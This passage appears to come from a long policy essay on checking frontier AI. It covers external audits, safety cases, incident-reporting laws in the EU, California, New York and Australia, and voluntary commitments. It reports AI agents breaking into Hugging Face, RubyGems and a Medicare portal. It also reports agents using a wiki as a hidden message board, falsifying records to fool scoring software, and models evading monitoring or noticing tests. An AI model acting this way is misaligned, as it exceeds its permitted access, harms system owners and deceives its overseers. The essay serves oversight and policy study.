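Critics say this falls short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security or intellectual property grounds, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose in Amodei's proposal. Three former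 OpenAI safety researchers also see the agreements as a retreat.

In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says only that assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". It linked the agreements to its commitments under the voluntary White House accord, which also provides for an external auditor. The critics are right about access, but the projects are quite well aimed at the evaluation gap. They include two checks that a compliance audit might leave out: Transluce will examine the tests themselves, and Apollo will compare what models did in tests with what they did when OpenAI's staff used them.

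The limits on publication could still weaken the results. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce cannot publicly share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This gap matters because an internal model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

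Some politicians want to make such access compulsory. The final report of Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence envisages embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities, according to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman. Almost all frontier training happens outside Australia, so the committee suggests that developers training offshore could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. The committee's recommendations do not bind the government, which has separately announced plans for a law that would require independent evaluation.

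A voluntary system is also unfair in a way that a law could fix. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers risk embarrassment and legal trouble over evaluators' findings only if they let evaluators in. As a result, the most careful companies could end up with the worst published records.

### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

Access achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to measure how often someone does. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

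The researchers then kept only the findings that were adverse, rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. This left 211. Using the developers' frameworks was sensible because a company can't easily dismiss a risk it has itself described as serious. Of the 211, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

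They found no specific and proportionate response from the company on the public record for 154 of those 179 findings (86%). A response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, which it announced as a fix for Amazon's jailbreak, would meet this definition, but a general statement that a company takes safety seriously would not.

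Governments did little better. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The main limit of the 86% figure is that companies may fix faults without saying so. A developer might patch a weakness quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or retrain a model for several reasons without citing any of them. Either would count as no response. The 86% therefore measures missing public evidence, and the share of faults that companies left alone is probably lower. Nobody outside the companies knows how many they silently fixed, but if it were half of the 154, 77 significant findings would still have gone without a fix, or 43% of the total.

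Deciding whether a response was proportionate also takes some judgement, and companies had little time to respond to the latest reports. Casper also has a view on the remedy, having co-written *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. None of this undermines the narrower conclusion that the public usually cannot tell whether a serious outside finding changed anything. That is a problem for anyone who treats outside testing as a safeguard, because an evaluator's warning reduces risk only if someone acts on it.

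### What tests of behaviour cannot verify

A more basic objection is that auditors may be unable to verify the most important claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will resist early steps towards a loss of human control, and has limited ability to cause a catastrophe. But auditors mostly have behavioural tests, which, as Liu also argued, cannot distinguish a model with a hidden objective from one without.

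Long tasks make safety evaluation harder, because an agent's small deviations can add up to a large one that no short test would reveal. Test results are also weaker evidence if a model can tell it is being tested, since it may behave differently once deployed.

Seth and Sankarapu call a claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They also say a law or standard has an "audit gap" when it requires evidence that depends on a higher level of access than independent verifiers can routinely get. They distinguish five levels, from lowest to highest: observing behaviour, reading documents, seeing part of a model's internals, seeing all of them, and working inside a developer on a state's behalf.

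Each of the seven main laws and standards they examined had such a gap in at least one of its claims. They rated California's SB 53 among the worst because they read its catastrophic-risk provisions as assuming evidence from inside the model, which verifiers do not normally have.

That reading of the law is disputable, because a developer can comply with SB 53 without proving that its model has no hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that satisfying a law differs from verifying the claim behind it, and that their ratings involve judgement. They also based *V* on access that was routine in 2024 and 2025, before METR's team began working inside Anthropic. Their argument is stronger as a warning against treating a passed audit as proof of safety than as a finding that the laws demand the impossible.

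Seth and Sankarapu say behavioural tests are often adequate for showing that a model has a certain ability, or for measuring bias or robustness within stated bounds. For hidden aims, they also want evidence from inside the model, for example from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. In one study they cite, probes detected 95–99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

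Even with those figures, most of a probe's flags would be wrong if deception were rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 of a model's replies is deceptive. In 100,000 replies, a probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. An auditor could use the flags to decide which replies to read, but not as proof that a model is deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone, and auditors can use them only if the developer gives access to the model's internals.

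### What reviewers found missing from a safety case

Auditors can also examine the argument a developer builds on its tests. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers examined a safety case Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They each worked about one day a week for three months and had little contact with the company.

DeepMind claimed that Gemini could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness (a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running) to cause such harm. It cited tests indicating that Gemini lacked at least one of these. The reviewers praised the argument's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish its evaluations, but found large omissions.

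They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so they had to adopt their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. It also did not specify whether "the model" included memory, tools and filters. Google has about 185,000 employees, but the safety case covered "internal deployment" without explaining which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight.

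The case also did not say when it would expire. It relies partly on the model lacking situational awareness, but that ability makes a model more useful, so a developer will probably try to improve it. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to explain what observation would invalidate the case. They also received no hazard analysis and no estimate of how rigorous the case needed to be, given what could go wrong.

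The reviewers then challenged DeepMind's reasoning that, because people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. They found no worked example or formal threat model behind this, and offered two counter-examples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

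Only the CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' own $1 billion definition of severe harm, and both incidents were accidents. Still, one clear counter-example is enough to undermine the premise that ordinary oversight prevents such harm, though it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. DeepMind may have had some of the missing analysis in its internal files, which is a reason to let reviewers see those files.

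### What auditors can check

The reviewers found all this without testing the model or looking inside it. This suggests, in reply to Seth and Sankarapu, that an audit can be valuable even if auditors never determine a model's "real" goals. Much of the evaluation gap comes from ordinary facts about products and companies, which auditors can check.

An auditor with access to the developer's records could confirm that the model on sale is the one the developer tested, with the same system prompt and filters. The public cannot check this. For example, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests before launch, but the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, so buyers had to take the company's word that the fix worked.

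Auditors can test a company's monitoring by trying to defeat it. METR did this at Anthropic in March and lists a similar three-week exercise with Redwood Research at OpenAI. Auditors can also use a company's records to trace what happened to warnings. An auditor reviewing how OpenAI's staff handled alerts might have questioned their decision in June to let the ExploitGym run continue, but only if the review had happened in time.

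Like developers, evaluators worry about exposing secrets, because developers who see their tests could train models to pass them. MINT Research describes a pilot that gives evaluators secure access and involves AVERI, an auditing institute led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Google DeepMind's researchers say that under this arrangement "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". If this works at scale, auditors could reuse a good test, because running it would not reveal it to the developer.

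Scale is a harder problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners. The investigators at OpenAI had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, describing the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

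Sampling can help with routine matters. If an auditor picks 300 alerts at random and finds that staff handled every one properly, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share they mishandled. But a single mishandled alert can be a serious one, and a random sample would probably miss it. Auditors therefore also need to examine the most serious alerts closely, which takes people who know the company's systems.

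### Who pays the auditor, and who has to respond

An auditor whose income depends on a developer has a reason to go easy on it. Several people could do the paying and choosing:

- **The developer does both**, as in Illinois. This is quick to set up, but a company can look for a lenient auditor, and auditors know it.
- **Donors pay and the developer invites.** METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably afford to refuse bad terms. The developer can still decline to invite it, and relying on donors gives a small number of them a lot of influence over what gets tested.
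- **Developers pay into a fund and a public body assigns the auditor.** This breaks the link between a favourable report and the next contract. It needs a competent public body, and enough qualified auditors to assign.

Public assignment of auditors looks like the best protection against pressure from developers, but the field is so small that strict rules could leave nobody to do the work. Auditors can have close ties to developers. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before hiring it as an assessor, and that Goodfire turned it down. Until there are more auditors, disclosing payments, job offers and publication terms would at least let readers judge a report for themselves. METR, for example, noted that OpenAI had to approve its GPT-5.6 Sol summary.

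An independent audit does not oblige a developer to act on its findings. In its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) said it expected the company to revise the public version, and promised a further review if the changes affected METR's opinion. That exchange worked because Anthropic was willing to take part.

Charnock and colleagues want a firmer process, in which a named senior employee would answer for the company's response and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The developer would publicly report which recommendations it will adopt and how, and later how much progress it has made. As the practice matures, evaluators would take particularly serious concerns to a government body if all else failed.

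A law could turn this into a duty to respond. For each serious finding, the developer might have 30 days to fix the fault, restrict the model or publish its reasons for disagreeing. The auditor would then test the fix on the version people use and publish the outcome. A developer that had already fixed the fault would only have to say so and allow the check, which would take little effort and remove most of the uncertainty in the Belfer Center's count. Where publishing a fix would help attackers, the developer could report to a regulator first and to the public once the weakness was fixed.

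## The case for mandatory incident reporting

An audit examines one developer for a few weeks or months, while people use its models every day. If tests miss some failures, those failures will appear in real use, and often only the developer has records of them. Supporters of mandatory reporting want developers to tell a public authority about serious failures so that regulators and other developers can learn from them.

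Real use also reveals failures too rare to appear in tests. A service with ten million conversations a day will produce a one-in-ten-million failure about once a day, though someone still has to notice and report it.

Developers already share some information voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, so it would probably exclude a chatbot that encourages emotional reliance. The institute also found few details of how members use it.

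### From an incident to a better test

A report can correct an evaluation if it leads to four pieces of work.

1. The developer records what the model did, which version did it and in what setting, and sends this to the authority.
2. Investigators find out why the tests gave no warning. Perhaps no test covered the behaviour, the model recognised the test, or the deployed product had a tool that the tested one lacked.
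3. Evaluators build a new test and run it on the model that failed. If that model passes, the test has probably missed the cause.
4. The developer corrects the model and runs the new test again. Other developers run it on their own models.

Anthropic did much of this voluntarily after its models broke into outside companies. It built the kind of hacking exercise it had lacked and confirmed that Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, usually failed it. It also ran the exercise on two other models.

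One developer's disclosure can also prompt another to search its own records, as OpenAI's did with Anthropic. A reporting duty would make such warnings depend less on a company's willingness to publish them.

Reports achieve little if nobody follows them up. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that incident reporting in healthcare works best when tied to standard corrective actions. Hospitals often skip that step. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* describes a US government review that had enough information to tell how hospitals responded to 48 recorded cases of patient harm. The hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11.

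### What the EU, California and New York require

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices in designing a reporting system, including who sends and receives reports, how far a risk must have materialised before a report is due, how to enforce the duty to report, and what happens after a report arrives. The three main sets of rules for frontier developers differ most on deadlines and penalties.

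| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | The same categories as California |
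| Who reports to whom | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" under the Act. Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
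| Near misses | No general duty | Only some deception | Only some deception |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| In force | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

The two American laws set a very high bar for harm. The text published by the New York State Senate defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. California uses nearly the same definition.

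The deception category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. This is the part of the American laws best suited to revealing an evaluation gap, but the developer has to decide whether the risk has materially increased.

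California's law was in force during the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack probably did not meet any of these definitions. Nobody was hurt, and nobody has reported damage close to a billion dollars. The agents experimented with falsifying their records, but mostly to deceive the scoring software, so lawyers could argue either way about the deception category. GPT-4o's flattery would almost certainly not have qualified.

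The EU has a lower bar, but someone must usually link the model to a serious harm. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, treats an incident as the cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, even if the link is indirect. That test suits a faulty medical device better than a chatbot that may have worsened a user's depression over several months.

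New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from the Californian law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that California requires a report only when an incident has definitely happened, whereas New York requires one when there is a reasonable belief that it has. A developer in New York could not wait for a full investigation before telling the state.

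The penalties also differ widely. For a developer with annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. Both American laws require smaller frontier developers to report too, but the penalties for not reporting apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Other developers may learn little from these reports. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) exempts them from the state's public-records law. The office can share them with other government bodies, and from 2028 it will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year. Secrecy protects security details and may encourage candour, but evaluators at other companies cannot build a test from aggregated information.

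### The Medicare portal case

Australia is planning a reporting law because of an incident that did little direct harm. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending accessed three Australian government websites, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent gathered public information but also opened private files containing general Medicare data. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's own review found that the agent had not accessed patient records.

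OpenAI discovered the incident in August. Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September, but the company did not formally notify the government until about a week later, through a low-level public email inbox.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents. The federal police later said they had not opened a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

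The government responded on 10 November. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. His government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by public agencies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour and hacking by agents, with deadlines.

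The planned law, part of the Australian AI Standards, would require frontier AI companies to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents "rapidly"
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

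A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government has not yet published a bill, so it is not yet clear what will count as an incident or how many hours or days "rapidly" will mean. It expects to give more details by the end of 2026 and to introduce legislation in 2027.

In the Medicare case, a reporting deadline could have shortened the time between OpenAI's discovery in August and its notice in September, but not the period from June to August, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Shortening that earlier period requires better monitoring or a way for the owners of affected systems to report what they see. New York's law partly provides such a way, because it also lets members of the public report incidents.

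### What the European Commission learned and how

Developers have told the Commission about some of their worst incidents. In Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic both told them about their models' break-ins before going public. OpenAI also filed a formal report on Hugging Face.

Experts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, of the think tank Centre for European Policy, thinks the attack probably fell outside the reporting duty, which applies to models on the market and not to testing before release. He points out that aviation investigators cover accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones, and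 he wants the European Commission to set out how developers should report incidents in pre-release tests.

The attack fits the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fairly easily, so the main doubt is whether the Act applies to models in testing. MLex (2026) reports that the incidents have led lawmakers and legal experts to ask whether the Act needs updating.

The rules are less clear about incidents with no obvious victim. Four outside researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. In some cases the agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the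 hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any of the code's deadlines applied.

News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Swissinfo and CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* both say that a Commission spokesman confirmed on 7 September that it had. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published 11 days later, says it had not. The outlets may have understood the spokesman differently, because in the remarks they quote, he confirms a report from OpenAI but does not name the incident it covered.

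On 11 September, independent researchers published evidence that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. The European Commission told Euractiv that it knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

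Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. If OpenAI's account is right, a narrow reading might well exclude the RubyGems incident. But the developer then decides whether its own incident is serious enough to report, using evidence the regulator may not have seen.

The Commission has had to ask for information that the reports left out. Its first formal requests, in August, were fairly general. Mondaq reports that in one set the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Around the time of the Web Summit in Lisbon in November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about specific incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved.

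Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Under those conditions, a reporting law cannot give regulators a reliable count of incidents, however heavy its fines. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may help when staff know about a failure that their employer has not reported.

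### Failures that cause no harm

The Commission's experience supports a common objection to these laws, which is that thresholds based on harm exclude many of the small failures that best reveal an evaluation gap. An agent that leaves its test environment without doing harm still shows that the environment doesn't contain it. Whether serious harm follows may depend on what the agent happens to find outside.

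OpenAI's agents gave several such warnings in 2026. They began using the German wiki in May, reportedly targeted RubyGems the same month and entered the Medicare portal in June. A team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A duty to report any escape from a test environment would have applied from then. Nobody can know whether a regulator would have acted on such a report, but an outsider might have questioned the purpose of the agents' message board.

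Hospitals have a similar problem with narrow definitions. Of the 266 cases of patient harm in the US review, 49% were missing from the hospitals' own reporting systems. In 46% of those missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. Even clear duties did not guarantee a report, as hospitals reported only five of the 15 recorded cases that federal or state rules required them to report.

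BSA, a software industry trade association, makes a reasonable case for limiting mandatory reporting to serious harm to health, infrastructure or fundamental rights. Hadrien Valembois, who works on European policy for BSA, warned that if companies had to report every time a model "hiccups", the system would become "noisy, costly, and less capable" of finding serious incidents.

At the rate GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true, ten million replies a day would contain more than 32,000 cases. If developers had to report each one separately, no regulator could read all the reports, and most would contain nothing new.

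Under a near-miss reporting rule, developers could report serious incidents within days and less urgent failures in a monthly summary, with a count for each category and a few detailed examples. The entry for facts a model made up would need only one line, giving the forecast rate (127 per 100,000) and the observed rate (322 per 100,000). Individual reports could cover a short list of events, such as an agent gaining access that its task did not allow, a model disabling its monitoring, or a model giving a false account of a consequential action.

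A developer can usually establish that an agent entered a system without permission before establishing how much harm resulted. A reporting threshold based on what the model did is therefore better suited to the early stages of an investigation. It also gives the developer less room to argue that a report is unnecessary, although some cases would still be borderline.

### Whether penalties discourage developers from looking

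The other objection is that punishment gives developers a reason not to search for failures. A company that never looked for break-ins would have less to disclose than Anthropic did, and might appear safer.

Penalising developers for failures they report can discourage them from looking for failures. Suppose a failure carries a penalty of *F* and an outsider has a probability *q* of discovering it. A developer that finds and reports the failure pays *F*, while one that never looks pays only *qF* on average. If the law waives the penalty for prompt reports, the developer that looks pays only the cost of the search, while the one that doesn't look still faces an expected penalty of *qF*. But with a penalty of $1 million and a 10% chance of discovery, that expected penalty is only $100,000, which may be less than the cost of a thorough search. Protection for developers that report therefore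 works best alongside a substantial penalty for those that do not.

An incident report might help a victim to sue, or reveal that a large developer had broken its own safety framework, which both American AI laws penalise. Neither law fines a developer merely for having an incident. Australia is considering making it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. As liability increases, a company's lawyers will worry more about what a search might find.

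American aviation dealt with this problem in the 1970s. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same after a similar misunderstanding about when it was safe to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

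The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before adding a report to its database, and issues alerts about hazards. The FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

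A pilot who files a report within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, though the FAA can still investigate using other evidence and record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents, which aircraft operators must report separately to the National Transportation Safety Board. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports show which problems exist but not how common they are.

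Australia's parliamentary committee proposes a similar measure called limited-use protection. Piper Alderman explains that regulators could not base penalties on information that companies had to report about possible unauthorised activity, but could still investigate independently and impose penalties where appropriate. The committee's October advice concerned voluntary disclosures by companies, so the final version goes further. The government's announcement did not mention the protection, though the government has accepted the review's recommendation to explore it.

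The EU offers companies that report incidents less protection. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure companies, but it does not stop the AI Office from using the reported facts in an enforcement case.

The aviation precedent is an imperfect match because it protects individual pilots, many of whom made an honest mistake, while limited-use protection for AI incidents would cover some of the world's richest companies. There are also so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. These differences are reasons to protect individual employees who report, and to withdraw a company's protection if it reports late, leaves out important facts or knowingly allowed the failure. Victims should also keep their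 right to sue.

### What a report would need to contain

Most reporting forms cover what happened, which does not show whether evaluations failed. Developers will use New York's form to report the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. They could complete all four parts truthfully without revealing whether their tests had predicted the failure.

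The EU code calls for much more, including the chain of events, the model involved, a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, including near misses. It does not specifically call for the developer to compare the incident with its evaluations. Staff at the AI Office could make the comparison, because the office also receives the developer's safety reports on its models, but they would have to work out which earlier test was relevant.

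A report designed to reveal an evaluation gap would add:

- **The prediction.** The developer would name the relevant test, its date and its result, with a forecast rate if there was one. If no test covered the behaviour, the report would state that.
- **The differences between the tested and deployed systems.** These include the model version, system prompt, memory, tools, filters and level of monitoring.
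- **The amount of use.** A count of failures means little without the number of conversations or tasks in which they could have occurred.
- **The chance of detection.** The developer would estimate what share of such failures its monitors catch, and explain how it knows.
- **The new test.** The developer would give results for the model that failed and for the corrected version.

The prediction matters most, and the developer should record it before release. Otherwise the developer could decide after an incident that some ambiguous result had been a warning, or that the failure was an acceptable risk all along. OpenAI showed this is possible by publicly registering its forecasts for GPT-5.4. "No test covered this" is also a valuable answer. It would have been correct for GPT-4o's flattery, and other developers would have learned from it which test to build.

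An incident count is hard to interpret without the forecast rate, the number of tasks and the monitors' detection rate. In a hypothetical case, a developer forecasts that its agent will exceed its permissions in two of every million tasks. Customers run 50 million tasks in a month, so the developer expects 100 cases. Its monitors find 150, but they caught only half of the violations planted in trials, so the true number is probably nearer 300, three times the forecast. A report giving only the 150 cases would not have shown that the evaluation was wrong, and a report that left out the detection rate would have made the gap look much smaller.

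The developer will not know the cause or have a new test within 72 hours, so later reports could add both. Its first report could give the facts of the incident and the recorded prediction, which it should already have on file. The EU code already provides for a final report within 60 days after a developer resolves an incident, and that report could include the retest results. The authority could then send other developers a description of the failure and the test, without the company's name or details that would help an attacker, and ask them to run the test on their own models.

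## The case for voluntary commitments and existing law

Conditional release, compulsory audits and compulsory incident reports all require new legal duties. Many US officials, and some companies and scholars, think such duties would be a mistake. They accept that tests can mislead, but want developers to improve the tests, keep public promises and answer for any harm under existing law. The Trump administration has adopted this approach as policy and is now trying it with six of the largest AI companies.

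### Putting an unsettled science into law

Evaluation methods change faster than statutes. Suppose that in 2024 a legislature had banned any chatbot that refused fewer than 95% of the harmful requests on an official list. Developers could have complied by making their models refuse more, including when a person in crisis asked about suicide. Anthropic now argues against judging models this way, but developers would still have to meet the 95% threshold until legislators amended the law. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* argues more generally that a framework prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete.

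Mandating a safety test would be even harder for AI agents, because a legislature choosing one today would be guessing. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that nobody has a standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. Testers used to check whether the agent booked the right flight, which misses any serious mistake it made on the way.

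Supporters can also point out that no law required recent improvements in testing, such as OpenAI's deployment simulation and Anthropic's hacking exercise with no permitted solution. On this view, developers should improve flawed tests, and attaching a legal trigger to those tests would only make their errors more harmful. For example, a test that overstates the danger could keep a harmless product off the market.

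I think this is a strong argument against naming a particular test in a statute.

This argument is weaker against a duty that does not prescribe a particular test, such as a duty to record a forecast before release and later report how it compared with real use. Anthropic also built its new exercise only after its models had broken into outside companies. Better tests take time to develop, and people keep using the model in the meantime.

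Supporters also worry about small developers, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A hypothetical programme costing $5 million a year would take 0.025% of revenue for a developer with sales of $20 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $50 million. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat". Legislators can exempt small companies, as Illinois did in its audit law, but a small developer with a dangerous model then escapes the rule.

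Voluntary commitments don't fully avoid this problem either. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary hostile to the big developers' safety campaign, argues that if these developers' promises become law, the companies will have written rules they already follow. The libertarian Cato Institute, which broadly supports the promises, concedes that smaller companies had no say in them.

### The June executive order

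President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary process with three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability.
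2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline to take part in the voluntary process. The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release, so officials who found a serious danger could not use it to block the model. Ten days after the order, the government used an export control to force Claude Fable 5 out of service. A developer might therefore cooperate partly to avoid something harsher.

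The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. The review also covers only hacking ability, so it would miss most faults in how a model behaves. The American AI Security Act would make a 30-day review compulsory and add weapons to its scope, but it also focuses on capabilities.

Officials had 60 days to design the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but the White House would not describe its contents. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and the White House does not appear to have published it since.

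If the test questions were public, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers could learn what the government considers dangerous. These are good reasons to keep the questions secret, but they don't apply to the procedure, such as who reviews a model or what officials do after a bad result.

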